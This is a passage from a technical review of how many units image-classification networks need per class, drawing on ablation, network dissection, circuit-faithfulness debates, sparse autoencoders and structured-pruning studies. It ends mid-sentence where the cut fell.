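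Random sets of units work because the units' activations overlap. When a set contained more than about 20% of the layer's units, it gave about the same accuracy as an equal number of the directions along which the layer's activations vary most. Training on deliberately misleading pictures increased this redundancy, as did training on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of pictures. Dropout at rates from 0.1 to 0.8 and a penalty on correlated units made almost no difference, although both should in theory have spread the information more evenly. Nanda and colleagues suspect that any wide enough layer becomes redundant.

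These results are consistent with the removal experiments, which keep the original output layer, because many units can carry the same information while that layer uses only a few of them. For example, if ten units all carry the same signal for snow, the original output layer might give one of them a weight of 10 and the other nine a weight of zero. Ablating that one unit would remove snow from the ski resort score completely, but a new output layer trained on any of the other nine would recover the signal.

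The two kinds of experiment also differ in their choice of units and in what they measure. Bau and colleagues removed the units that mattered most to one class, while Nanda and colleagues kept a random subset of units and measured average accuracy over all classes of a new task. This average also hides differences between classes. As they kept fewer units, accuracy became more unequal across classes, so a few classes accounted for much of the loss.

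### Depth and architecture

In convolutional networks, class information becomes more concentrated towards the output. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* found that in the deeper layers of ResNet-50, fewer channels accounted for most of each image's highest class score. Removing channels chosen for one class also harmed that class much more selectively from the seventh block onward than in earlier blocks, which may reflect a change in how the network represents meaning at that depth.

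*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found a similar trend in a vision transformer. It ranked the units of each block by how well they separated one class from 99 others, trained a small classifier on the best few, and tested it on different images. The score was the probability that the classifier ranked a picture of the class above a picture of another class, so chance is 0.5. In the early blocks, the best single unit scored 0.782 and the best eight together scored 0.884, while the late blocks reached 0.963. Pruning 70% of the weights hardly changed how many units a class needed. At 90%, the best single unit in the early blocks fell to 0.702, but the best eight still scored 0.857.

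Casper and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a layer's depth and its share of spare units. A deep layer can concentrate the evidence for each class in a few channels whether or not it has many spare channels.

Transformers may spread class information differently from convolutional networks. When the contribution-decomposition study applied its method to ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, targeted ablation worked less well than in ResNet-50. Classes may depend on more units in ViT-B, but the study treated image patches like positions in a feature map, and a better way of combining them might find more effective targets. Larger components of transformers do specialise. *Unified CNNs and transformers underlying learning mechanism reveals multi-head attention modus vivendi* (2025) trained vision transformers on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five. Each attention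 head, a component made up of many units, specialised in classes from a few groups, and this clustering was far stronger than random selection would produce.

### The number of classes

A layer of fixed width has fewer units per class when it has to distinguish more classes. Meir, Tzach and colleagues measured which classes each filter favours in *Towards a universal mechanism for successful deep learning* (2023). They froze a trained network up to a certain layer, trained a new output layer on top and then silenced every connection to it except those from one filter. A filter favours a group of classes if pictures of those classes raise the group's scores above a threshold. All other scores above the threshold count as noise.

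In VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, the noise per filter, measured as the number of above-threshold scores, fell from 988 in the second layer to 16 in the tenth, where accuracy stopped improving. An average filter in the tenth layer favoured 2.6 groups of two classes each, or 5.2 classes. The layer has 512 filters and the dataset has 100 classes, so about 27 filters favour an average class. The table repeats this calculation for other numbers of classes, using the tenth layer of VGG-16 and the last stage of EfficientNet-B0, a more compact design.

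| Network and filters in the layer | Classes to distinguish | Classes favoured by an average filter | Filters favouring an average class |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 512 | 10 | 2.9 | 150 |
| VGG-16, 512 | 20 | 4.4 | 113 |
| VGG-16, 512 | 100 | 5.2 | 27 |
| EfficientNet-B0, 1,280 | 100 | 3.6 | 46 |
| EfficientNet-B0, 1,280 | 1,000 | 15.4 | 20 |

These figures are products of averages, and for EfficientNet-B0 with 100 classes Meir and colleagues give about 64 filters per class instead of 46. With either figure, the number of classes per filter rises with the total number of classes, but less than proportionally, so each class gets a smaller share of the filters. *The mechanism underlying successful deep learning* (2023) supports the first row. In the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, nearly every filter favoured a single group of about three classes, which again gives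 each class roughly 150 of the 512 filters.

The test with random units is consistent with this. A new output layer needed between 1.7 and 5 times as many units for CIFAR-100 as for CIFAR-10, which is less than the tenfold increase in classes. The number of classes can't be the only influence, since the 37 pet breeds needed no more units than the ten classes of CIFAR-10. ImageNet includes many breeds of dogs and cats, so the networks had probably already learned to tell such animals apart.

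A filter that favours a class isn't necessarily needed to recognise that class, especially since Meir and colleagues used a new output layer. But the counts suggest a likely reason why Morcos and colleagues found no link between selectivity and damage in the later layers of their CIFAR-10 network. If 150 channels favour each class, removing one leaves 149 others. The last convolutional layer of the AlexNet for scenes has 256 units for 365 classes. Even if each unit favoured ten classes, an average class would have only about seven units, and removing one could well reduce accuracy on that class substantially.

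## Does a small set of sufficient units explain how a class is recognised?

In the VGG-16 scene network, 20 of the 512 units in one layer are nearly enough to tell ski resorts from other scenes, and the four most important of them respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. To conclude that the network recognises a ski resort by finding these four things, we have to assume that the units detect what their labels name and that single units are the right parts for describing the network. We also have to assume that the 20 units work the same way in the intact network as they do when the other 492 are off.

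### Matching units to visual concepts

The labels come from network dissection, which Bau and colleagues use to compare a unit's activation with visual concepts. For each unit, they find the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 1% of all positions in all images. The positions above the threshold form the unit's active region. A separate network marks where each of 1,825 objects, parts, materials and colours appears. The match between a unit and a concept is their intersection over union, or IoU:

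IoU = (share of positions in both the active region and the concept) / (share of positions in at least one of them).

Each unit is labelled with the concept it matches best, and matches below 4% do not count. The units of the last convolutional layer match 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, although the network was trained only on scene labels.

These scores are low for units called "detectors". The network's airplane unit has an IoU of 9.0%. If airplanes covered 1% of all positions, as the unit's active region does, only about a sixth of that region would lie on airplanes. This is still far better than chance, since a region placed at random would score 0.5%. Even a good detector can score low, because a unit active at 1% of positions can't score above 10% on a concept that covers 10% of them, and the network that marks the concepts makes mistakes. On ImageNet, a threshold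 on the airplane unit's peak activation separated airliners and warplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy.

For each unit, Bau and colleagues also counted the classes that have it among their four most important units. Units that matter to more classes match concepts better, which fits the idea that the network assembles scenes from reusable parts such as snow and trees. Concept labels are less reliable for units that matter to one class or none, and the network may use some of these units to distinguish a ski resort from other snowy mountains.

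Another of their experiments supports the ski resort account without removing any units. They changed a photograph of a ski resort too slightly for a person to notice, and the network labelled it a bedroom. The change lowered the activation of the snow, mountain, house and tree units and raised that of units for beds, people's heads and sofas. Across 1,000 altered images, the units that changed most were those most important to the original class and the false one. This is good evidence that the important units influence the label in the intact network, but weaker evidence about ordinary photographs, because the alteration is designed to change the class scores and may work through whichever units do so most easily.

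### Units and random directions

At each position in the image, the activations of a layer with 256 units form a point in a space with one axis per unit. The next layer can use any weighted sum of these activations, which corresponds to a direction in that space, so information about a class need not lie along any single unit's axis.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by comparing the removal of single units with the removal of random directions, each a mixture of all the units. To remove a direction, they randomly rotated the space of unit activations, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated the space back. The rotations alone leave the network unchanged. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and the last group of layers in ResNet18, removing a unit did more damage to the worst-hit class than removing a random direction. It also reduced overall accuracy more, but the difference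 was tiny.

A rotation preserves the sum of the squared activations, so a full set of random directions has the same total as the full set of units. The extra damage from removing units therefore can't be explained by removing more activation overall. This damage suggests that class information is partly aligned with the units, possibly because the activation function sets negative values to zero separately for each unit.

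However, this control shows only that units are better than arbitrary directions, not that they are the best directions. Suppose the signal for snow is spread equally over five units. Removing one of them takes away a fifth of the signal, while removing a random direction takes away 1/256 of it on average. Removing a unit would therefore have a larger effect, even though the natural part is a combination of all five units.

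### Units that respond to several things

Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a common explanation called superposition, in which a network may represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction instead of its own unit.

A label from network dissection covers only the best-matching concept and only the strongest 1% of a unit's activations. A unit labelled "snow" might also respond to white tablecloths. Removing it would make the network worse at recognising both ski resorts and restaurants, but the label would explain only the effect on ski resorts. Superposition can also make a sufficient set large even when the class depends on few signals. If the snow signal is spread over 20 units that also do other jobs, an experimenter has to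 keep all 20 to preserve it.

Looking at the pictures that most activate a unit does not solve this, because even when those pictures have something in common, they do not show that the unit affects the label. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) instead gives a vision model a blank white image, switches on one feature inside the model, and has a connected language model describe what appears to be in the image.

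### States the network never meets

Turning off 492 of 512 units puts the network in a state that no photograph would produce. In the three fully connected layers that follow VGG-16's last convolutional layer, some neurons may normally be kept at zero by evidence for kitchens or beaches. Without that evidence, they may become active and raise the ski resort score. The network could then still recognise the class, but partly through neurons that would be inactive if it were intact.

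Hadad and colleagues measured how much a sufficient set depends on the values that replace the other units. They searched small image networks for sets that kept the output scores within a fixed tolerance of the full network's when the other units were set to zero or to their means. The units were neurons for MNIST and whole filters for the other datasets. They then used a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output instead of sampling images. It checked whether the scores stayed within the tolerance for every value the removed units could take on a continuous range of inputs. A third search used the verifier at every step, so all of its sets passed this check.

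| Dataset | Units kept, zero replacement | Sets that pass | Units kept, mean replacement | Sets that pass | Units kept, verified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1 | 46.4% | 64.1 | 33.3% | 65.6 |
| MNIST (digits) | 20.0 | 58.0% | 19.2 | 55.7% | 17.0 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 32.6 | 38.0% | 33.4 | 40.5% | 34.3 |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 5.8 | 57.1% | 5.4 | 63.3% | 5.4 |

Between a third and two thirds of the ordinary sets passed. The verified sets were about the same size, so a set can be small without depending on one replacement value, but you can't tell from its size whether it does. Failing the check doesn't always mean a wrong label, because the tolerance applies to the scores. The main obstacle is computing time. The verified search took about an hour and a half per set on CIFAR-10, against 0.1 seconds for the search with zeros, and current verifiers can't handle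 large networks.

### Different routes to the same answer

A set can match the full network on every possible input and still reach the answer in a different way. The exclusive-or network of Hadad and colleagues has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and always outputs x₂. One component outputs x₂ directly, so it is sufficient by itself. Two other components output x₁ and "x₁ exclusive-or x₂", which combine to give x₂, so this pair is also sufficient, and neither member can be dropped. The two sets share no components and compute the answer differently, but comparing their outputs cannot distinguish them.

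A dispute about language models shows that this can happen in trained networks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 non-zero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they trained an on-off switch for every node, meaning a neuron or a similarly small part. They trained the switches to perform the task well with few nodes, holding switched-off nodes at their average activation. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar quality. Keeping only the circuit preserved performance and removing it did severe damage, so Gao and colleagues called the circuits necessary and sufficient.

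Jacob Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on short stories. He mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, but found several signs that the circuits misdescribe the model:

- He pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which "is" had to follow a male name and "when" a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she" correctly.
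- Some nodes changed their role. One responded to male names in the full model and to female names, with the opposite sign, in the pruned one.
- He pruned a model for choosing "him" or "her" using only sentences that name one man and one woman. When both names had the same gender, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the pruned circuits gave it a probability near zero.

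The last result is the most damaging, because a circuit that describes how the model works should succeed where the model does. In *Why you should try degrading NN behavior in experiments*, Dmitry Vaintrob raises the related worry that an experiment may combine pieces of other circuits into one that looks coherent.

Drori also found that normalisation can make pruned circuits look smaller than they should. His models rescale activations to a standard size, which amplifies a weak signal when pruning has removed most other activity. When he fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger, although they still did not always generalise like the model. Vision transformers have the same kind of normalisation. Networks with batch normalisation are less prone to this problem, because they normally use fixed scales after training.

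The ski resort set is less open to this objection than a circuit found with trained switches. There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, and a search for good performance can find combinations that work by chance. Bau and colleagues instead chose their units by the effect of removing each one on its own, without testing for combinations that work well alone, so the 20 units are unlikely to owe their success to a chance selection. But the later layers may still process the signals from these units differently when the other units are off.

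### Sets that do better than the network

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) looked for sufficient channels in ResNet-101 for 100 ImageNet classes. A standard method scores the channels on 50 pictures of a class and keeps the highest-scoring share of each layer. They repeated this 1,000 times, leaving out a random 60% or so of the pictures each time, and kept only the channels selected consistently enough to pass a statistical test. With their settings, this guarantees that adding, removing or replacing any one picture would not change which channels the test certifies.

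| Pictures | Full network | Best standard set | Best certified set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, the pictures used for selection | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-A, natural pictures chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| ImageNet-O, objects outside the 1,000 classes | 81% | 93% | 98% |

The figures are shares of pictures that received the expected class. On ImageNet, the certified sets contained 34% of the channels on average, about half as many as the standard sets.

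Anani and colleagues take the high scores as a sign that the certified channels capture the class itself and leave out misleading associations. For example, the procedure dropped channels that respond to hands and wrists from the set for digital watches. But if the intact network uses wrists as evidence for watches, a set without those channels doesn't explain how the network recognises them, even if it detects watches better. The network gets 7% of the ImageNet-A pictures right, so a set that explains it faithfully should also fail on most of them.

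Like any class accuracy, these scores also don't count false alarms, and the ImageNet-O result makes this a concern. Anani and colleagues describe those pictures as showing objects that belong to none of the 1,000 classes, so an answer counted as correct there is actually a false alarm.

The size of a sufficient set also depends on the search method. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) searched the vision transformer ViT-B for the connections sufficient to recognise each ImageNet class. The resulting circuits reached near-perfect accuracy with under 10% of the connections and were about ten times smaller than equally accurate circuits from the best rival method. Smaller circuits are easier to study, but a better search method may also be better at finding shortcuts.

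### Stricter tests

The simplest improvement is to test whether a set gives the same answers as the full network on new pictures, including the same mistakes, rather than whether it gives the correct labels. Pictures unlike those used to find the set are especially informative, as Drori's sentences with two names of the same gender were.

A reply to his post suggests a harder test, in which an adversary tries to make the set fail by choosing which of the other units to switch off. The ordinary test switches them all off. If the six-unit example from the first section had a seventh unit that lowered the lead by 2, the full lead would be 3. The strongest unit alone would still give a lead of 4 − 3 = 1, so it would pass the ordinary test. But if the adversary left the seventh unit on too, the lead would be −1 and the label would be wrong. The strongest unit passes the ordinary test only because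 that test also switches off the evidence against the class. The reply adds that the adversary needs limits, such as having to use the same choice for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it could exploit random noise and break even a faithful circuit.

Other controls test the search itself. Drori cites earlier work in which similar switches performed well on vision tasks in networks with random weights. If a search finds equally small and accurate sets in an untrained network, finding one in a trained network is weak evidence of what training produced. An experimenter could also test the search on a nonsense task, by grouping unrelated pictures under one label and seeing how many units the search needs to "recognise" them.

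Vaintrob proposes repeating an experiment on networks made worse in natural ways, such as by adding noise or using an earlier stage of training. A worse network should contain fewer unrelated processes that could produce the effect by accident. If the effect persists in the worse network and the intervention no longer reduces performance much, the circuit is more likely to be real.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

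If units mix several concepts, a set of features might explain a class better than a set of units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations h as a longer list z with few non-zero entries, then rebuilds h from that list. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) uses a standard form:

z = ReLU(W(h − b)), training loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|.

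ReLU sets negative values to zero, W and b are learned, and ĥ is the rebuilt version of h. A larger λ makes z sparser. Each entry of z is a feature with its own direction in activation space, so one feature can represent a snow signal that is spread over five units.

Such features can reproduce most of a vision model's behaviour. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses transcoders, which are similar but imitate what a layer computes from its input. It replaced all 12 multilayer perceptrons in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and tested the modified model on icons. Accuracy fell only from 74.3% to 72.9%, but the top answer changed for 9.8% of the pictures, which matters if the features are supposed to explain individual answers.

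Making features sparse can also discard information about classes. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) trained a linear ImageNet classifier on autoencoder features. For the sparsest autoencoders, the classifier was more accurate when it used the values from before the activation function.

*SALVE* (2025) ranks the features of a ResNet-18 by the size of their average activation on images of the class. Like a ranking of units by response, this ranking must be confirmed by an intervention.

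Work on language models gives further reasons for caution. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured how closely transcoders and neurons match the original layer's response to small changes in its input. In late layers, transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than neurons on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and the features that closely resembled single neurons accounted for almost all of the transcoders' score. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested transcoders that span several layers on a toy model whose workings were known in advance. The transcoders matched the model's output but wrongly represented its multi-step computation as a sum of single steps.

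Features also depend on the autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that autoencoders trained from different random starting points share fewer features as the number of features grows. Two researchers studying the same network could therefore find different sufficient sets of features for a class, even if they used the same search.

Counts of features and units are not directly comparable either. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), one language model has 239,616 neurons in its multilayer perceptrons, while its autoencoders have 425,984 features. More importantly, each feature is computed from a whole layer. Ten features might be enough to recognise a ski resort, but computing them could require all 512 units. Using features may therefore shorten the description of how a network recognises a class without reducing the number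 of units the network needs.

The results from vision models do not establish that a class needs fewer features than units. To test this, an experimenter could keep the best 20 features in one copy of a network and the best 20 units in another, treat everything else in the layer the same way, and compare how often each copy agrees with the intact network on new pictures.

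## How does accuracy change as fewer units are kept?

Engineers prune a network to get a smaller one that still works, so they usually retrain it as they remove units, which ablation experiments don't do. Their curves of accuracy against units kept therefore show how few units a network can work with after retraining, which may be far fewer than it used before.

### Score, remove, fine-tune, repeat

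Structured pruning repeats four steps on a trained network:

1. Score every unit by some measure of its importance.
2. Remove the units with the lowest scores.
3. Fine-tune the remaining weights.
4. Score the surviving units again, and continue until the network is small enough.

*A Benchmark Study of Neural Network Compression Methods for Hyperspectral Image Classification* (Shi, 2026) distinguishes three pruning schedules. One-shot pruning goes through the pruning steps once. Iterative pruning prunes one layer at a time and retrains the network before moving to the next. Multi-pass pruning goes over the whole network repeatedly, removing a little more each time.

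Pruning in repeated passes takes more training, but it reduces the risk of removing both of two interchangeable units, because once one is gone, the other scores high. In *Neural expressiveness for beyond importance model compression*, Maroudis and Xydis (2025) pruned an object detector in 16 rounds, fine-tuning for ten epochs after each.

### Formulas for scoring a unit

The simplest score for a filter is its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its weights:

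s = Σ |w|.

Li and colleagues used the L1 norm of each filter's weights to prune VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Computing this norm requires no images, but it doesn't account for the size of the filter's inputs or how later layers use its output.

Scores based on the loss take both into account. If a unit has activation a and the loss for a picture is L, setting the activation to zero changes the loss by roughly

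ΔL ≈ −a × ∂L/∂a.

This first-order estimate is activation times gradient, using the gradient of the loss instead of the class score. For a channel, the program sums the products over all positions. At the end of training, the estimated changes in loss average to about zero over the training pictures, because otherwise training could still lower the loss by making the unit's output slightly stronger or weaker. Pruning programs therefore take the absolute value for each picture before averaging.

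Once the average slope is zero, the cost of a removal depends on the curvature of the loss. Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla used this fact in Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method they published in 1990. Setting a weight w to zero raises the loss by about

ΔL ≈ ½ h w²,

where h = ∂²L/∂w² is the curvature. Suppose that one weight is 0.1 with a curvature of 200, and another is 1 with a curvature of 0.5. Removing the small weight raises the loss by 1.0, while removing the large one raises it by only 0.25, so ranking by size would remove the wrong weight first.

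The formula assumes that training has converged, and it scores each weight separately. If the loss depends only on the sum of two equal weights, removing both raises the loss four times as much as removing one, but adding their scores predicts only twice the increase. A related score for whole units, the Fisher score, replaces the curvature with squared gradients. It is half the average of (a × ∂L/∂a)² over the pictures.

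Maroudis and Xydis use neither the weights nor the loss. They turn a channel's feature map into ones where it is above zero and zeros elsewhere, and count the positions at which the maps of two pictures differ. The score is the average distance over all pairs of N pictures:

s = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ distance(i, j), over all pairs i < j.

With 60 pictures, the scores were nearly the same as with the whole training set. A channel that gives the same pattern for every picture scores zero. If a channel were active everywhere on a fraction q of the pictures and nowhere on the rest, its patterns for two random pictures would differ with probability 2q(1 − q). This is 0.50 for a channel active on half of the pictures, but only 0.18 for one active on a single class out of ten. Channels that respond to many classes therefore tend to score higher than channels specific to one.

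### Are large weights the important ones?

In July 2026, *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* tested whether larger weights matter more, as scores like the L1 norm assume. It tested single weights rather than whole units, in LeNet-5 (a small early network), ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. The researchers set one weight at a time to zero, ranked the weights by the accuracy lost, and compared this ranking with a ranking by magnitude. The top 10% of the two rankings overlapped by at most about 25%, compared with the roughly 10% expected if the rankings were unrelated.

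Noise probably accounts for part of the mismatch. In a network with millions of weights, removing one changes accuracy so little that chance largely determines the ranking, which moves the overlap towards the 10% expected from a random ranking. The paper acknowledges this and treats the overlap as most reliable for small networks such as LeNet.

The researchers also removed a tenth of the weights at a time, from the largest to the smallest, held them at zero and retrained the rest for 20 epochs. The networks recovered from losing any tenth except the one with the largest weights. In the two ResNets, removing a narrow band near the top 0.1% caused the lasting damage, and the networks recovered almost fully from losing other parts of the top tenth.

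The size of the accuracy drop is uncertain. The abstract reports accuracy 10–20% below the baseline after the top tenth of the weights is removed, while the results section reports that ResNets stay at about 10% on CIFAR-10, which is chance. The paper also gives no estimates of how much the results vary between runs. It suggests that the networks may have lost too much capacity, but the other tenths contain just as many weights, so the number removed can't explain the drop.

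Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, so it works as long as those are dispensable, even if some large weights are unimportant too. The low overlap therefore does not show that pruning by magnitude is wrong.

### The same share everywhere or one ranking

After scoring the units, an engineer has to decide how many to remove from each layer. The simplest rule is to remove the same share from every layer. The engineer can also rank all the units in one list and remove the lowest-scoring ones, so that layers with many low-scoring units lose more.

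Ranking filters from all layers in a single list requires scores that are comparable across layers, and L1 norms are not. A filter with 512 input channels has about 171 times as many weights as a filter of the same size that takes the image's three colour channels. If the weights were equally large on average, its score would be larger by the same factor, and pruning would remove most or all of the first layer's filters. Dividing each score by the average for its layer removes this bias. A single ranking can also remove every filter in a layer, which disconnects the input from the output unless the network has connections that bypass that layer.

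Ye, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Good Subnetworks Provably Exist*, use the loss to set the width of each layer. They remove all of a layer's filters, then add them back one at a time, each time choosing the filter that lowers the loss most, until the loss is within a set tolerance of the original network's. A layer whose filters are hard to replace therefore keeps more of them. After pruning every layer this way, they fine-tune the whole network.

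They tested the method on MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones, using ImageNet. At 220 million arithmetic operations per picture, their pruned network reached 71.6% accuracy, and a version with every layer narrowed equally reached 70.4%. When they kept the pruned network's layer widths but trained it from new random weights, it reached 70.8%. Better layer widths seem to account for about 0.4 points of the gain and the inherited weights for about 0.8, if the training runs were otherwise comparable.

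### Curves without retraining

In *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks*, Kuniya and Ohkubo (2026) measured how accuracy changes as units are removed without fine-tuning. They trained ten networks on MNIST, each with three hidden layers of 1,024 units according to the text, although their table of settings lists only two hidden layers. They removed the same number of units from every hidden layer, either at random or starting with the units with the smallest weights. Accuracy held up at first and then fell rapidly, as it would if the correct class lost its lead over the others at about the same point for many images.

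Merging units instead of deleting them could postpone the fall in accuracy. If two units always give the same output z, and the next layer multiplies one by 3 and the other by 2, together they contribute 5z. Deleting the first unit leaves only 2z, but merging the two into one unit with an outgoing weight of 5 preserves the full 5z.

Real units are only approximately alike, so Kuniya and Ohkubo first group units with similar incoming and outgoing weights. They then look for one unit that imitates each group. Their networks use the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1 and can be inverted. If t is the group's weighted average output for a picture, the new unit's weights w and bias b should satisfy

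ln(t / (1 − t)) ≈ w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b,

where z₁, z₂ and so on are the outputs of the layer below. With 10,000 training pictures, finding w and b is an ordinary least-squares problem.

This merging method kept the highest average accuracy of those tested on MNIST, and it stayed accurate at sizes where pruning by weight size had already failed. Under strong compression, merging gave much higher accuracy than pruning even when the network was fed random noise in place of pictures. Grouping units by their activations worked less well than grouping them by their weights. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the pattern was the same but the differences were smaller. Merged networks did better than pruned networks of the same size without retraining, so the size at which pruned networks lose accuracy is not the smallest at which a network can do the task.

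Some of the accuracy lost in pruning may come from a shift in the next layer's input rather than from lost information. A sigmoid unit outputs 0.5 when its input is zero, so deleting it also removes a roughly constant contribution to the next layer. *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (Mele, Castagna and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in an artificial two-class task. Without correction, the pruned network would have assigned nearly everything to one class and scored close to 50%. Adjusting a single number, the output bias, made the remaining information usable again.

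### How the choice of units changes the curve

Mele and colleagues chose which units to keep without using any labels. They recorded only the sign of each unit's output, so every picture produced a pattern of pluses and minuses. If one unit is dropped, patterns that differ only in that unit become indistinguishable. Mapping entropy measures the resulting loss:

S = Σ p log(p / p̄).

Here p is the frequency of a full pattern, and p̄ is an estimate of it from the units that remain: the frequency of the shortened pattern divided by the number of full patterns that match it. Suppose two patterns differ only in the dropped unit and make up 30% and 10% of the pictures. Then p̄ is 20% for both, and together they add 0.3 ln 1.5 + 0.1 ln 0.5, or about 0.05, to S. If each made up 20%, they would add nothing, even if they came from different classes. Low mapping entropy therefore doesn't guarantee that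 the remaining units distinguish the classes.

Mele and colleagues trained a network with 30 hidden units to tell handwritten ones from sevens at varying positions. When they kept between about three and 12 units, the sets with the lowest mapping entropy were more accurate than most random sets of the same size. With two units, every set did poorly. With more than 12, the advantage gradually disappeared, as it must for large sets, because any two sets of 22 units out of 30 share at least 14. They compared their sets only with random ones, so it is unclear whether choosing units by their weights or gradients would have worked better.

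The artificial task also revealed a problem with removing units in a fixed order. Its hidden units were of two types, either of which alone was enough to separate the classes. Late in training, the very small sets with the lowest mapping entropy consisted almost entirely of one type, while the best sets of ten or more units consisted almost entirely of the other. Removing units one by one from the best large set can't produce the best small set, because the large set doesn't contain all of the small set's units.

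Near-duplicate units can also make selection by mapping entropy keep more units than the task needs. Mele and colleagues trained a network with 25 hidden units to imitate one with five. The 25 units formed five groups of close copies, so one unit from each group would nearly have been enough. But the method selected equally from all five groups only when 15 units were kept, because it counts slight differences between copies as information to preserve.

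### Curves after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually lengthens the plateau. Ye and colleagues measured how MobileNetV2's accuracy on ImageNet changes with network size, fine-tuning for 150 epochs at each size. The last column gives the accuracy lost per 10 million operations removed since the row above.

| Operations per picture | Share kept | Accuracy | Points lost per 10 million operations |
|---|---|---|---|
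| 314 million | 100% | 72.0% | – |
| 258 million | 82% | 71.9% | 0.02 |
| 220 million | 70% | 71.6% | 0.08 |
| 201 million | 64% | 71.2% | 0.21 |
| 170 million | 54% | 70.4% | 0.26 |
| 152 million | 48% | 69.7% | 0.39 |
| 138 million | 44% | 68.8% | 0.64 |
| 107 million | 34% | 66.9% | 0.61 |

The first cuts in the table barely reduce accuracy, while the last reduce it about 30 times as much per operation removed. The decline steepens gradually, without the abrupt drop that Kuniya and Ohkubo saw in networks they did not retrain.

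The benefit of fine-tuning the weights kept from the original network, rather than retraining from scratch, depends on the network. At 170 million operations, fine-tuning gave 70.4% accuracy and retraining the same structure from random weights gave 69.0%. In a pruned MobileNetV3, the gap was 2.6 points. But in 2019 Liu and colleagues found that pruned VGG and ResNet models do at least as well when retrained from scratch as when fine-tuned. Ye and colleagues suggest that those pruned networks were still large enough to train easily, and that the pruning methods added a penalty during training that made the kept weights less useful.

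Accuracy after pruning also depends on the size of the original network. Ye and colleagues pruned three versions of MobileNetV2 to about 96 million operations. Accuracy was 66.2% when they started from 320 million operations, 65.6% from 220 million and 64.9% from 108 million. A larger network has more filters to choose from, so it can be a better starting point even though more of it has to be pruned.

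For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, Maroudis and Xydis report the following results with 100 epochs of fine-tuning.

| Reduction in operations | Reduction in weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 93.36% |
| 1.53 times | 1.69 times | 93.41% |
| 2.11 times | 2.87 times | 92.95% |
| 2.50 times | 4.3 times | 91.78% |
| 5.00 times | 21.5 times | 88.24% |

Accuracy barely changes until about half of the operations are gone. ResNet-110, which is about twice as deep as ResNet-56, lost only 0.59 points of accuracy when pruning cut its operations by a factor of 3.27, so deeper networks have more units to remove.

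The first two columns show that most of the removed filters came from the last layers, because weights fell 21.5-fold but operations only fivefold. In ResNet-56, a layer in the last of the three groups has 16 times as many weights as one in the first group, but it applies them to a feature map with a sixteenth of the positions, so both need about the same number of operations. Removing an equal share of every layer would therefore reduce weights and operations by similar factors. Filters in the last layers may have been removed more often because they tend to respond to fewer classes, which lowers their score under this criterion.

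Which method compares better depends on whether accuracy is plotted against the reduction in weights or in operations. Differentiable Transportation Pruning reached 86.18% accuracy on ResNet-56 after cutting weights by a factor of 20.79 and operations by a factor of 19.31. For a given number of weights, Maroudis and Xydis have the more accurate network. But their network is only two points more accurate and needs about four times as many operations.

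The same caution applies to ImageNet. Maroudis and Xydis cut the operations of ResNet-50 by a factor of 3.04 and its weights by a factor of 4.05, and accuracy fell from 76.13% to 69.36%. HRank, an older method in their comparison, cut operations by a factor of 4.17 and weights by a factor of 3.08, and accuracy fell from 76.15% to 69.00%. At about this accuracy, the newer criterion saves more memory and HRank saves more computation.

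Neither axis shows the number of units, and the fraction of weights kept isn't proportional to the fraction of units kept. Keeping half of the units in each of two neighbouring layers keeps only a quarter of the weights between them. In the MNIST networks of Kuniya and Ohkubo, keeping half of the hidden units keeps about a third of all weights rather than a quarter, because the input and output layers stay the same size. Accuracy therefore seems to start falling at a much smaller remaining fraction when it is plotted against weights than against units.

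### A formula for the whole curve

In *On the Predictability of Pruning Across Scales*, Rosenfeld, Frankle and colleagues (2020) found a formula for a network's test error as it loses individual weights. In each round, they removed the 20% of remaining weights with the smallest magnitudes across the whole network, reset the others to their values from the tenth epoch of training, and retrained. After k rounds, a share d = 0.8ᵏ of the weights remains, which is about 11% after 10 rounds and 1% after 20.

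On logarithmic axes, the error is first almost flat, then rises along a straight line as weights disappear, and finally levels off at a high value. The straight line is a power law, with the error proportional to 1/d^γ. A single formula covers all three parts:
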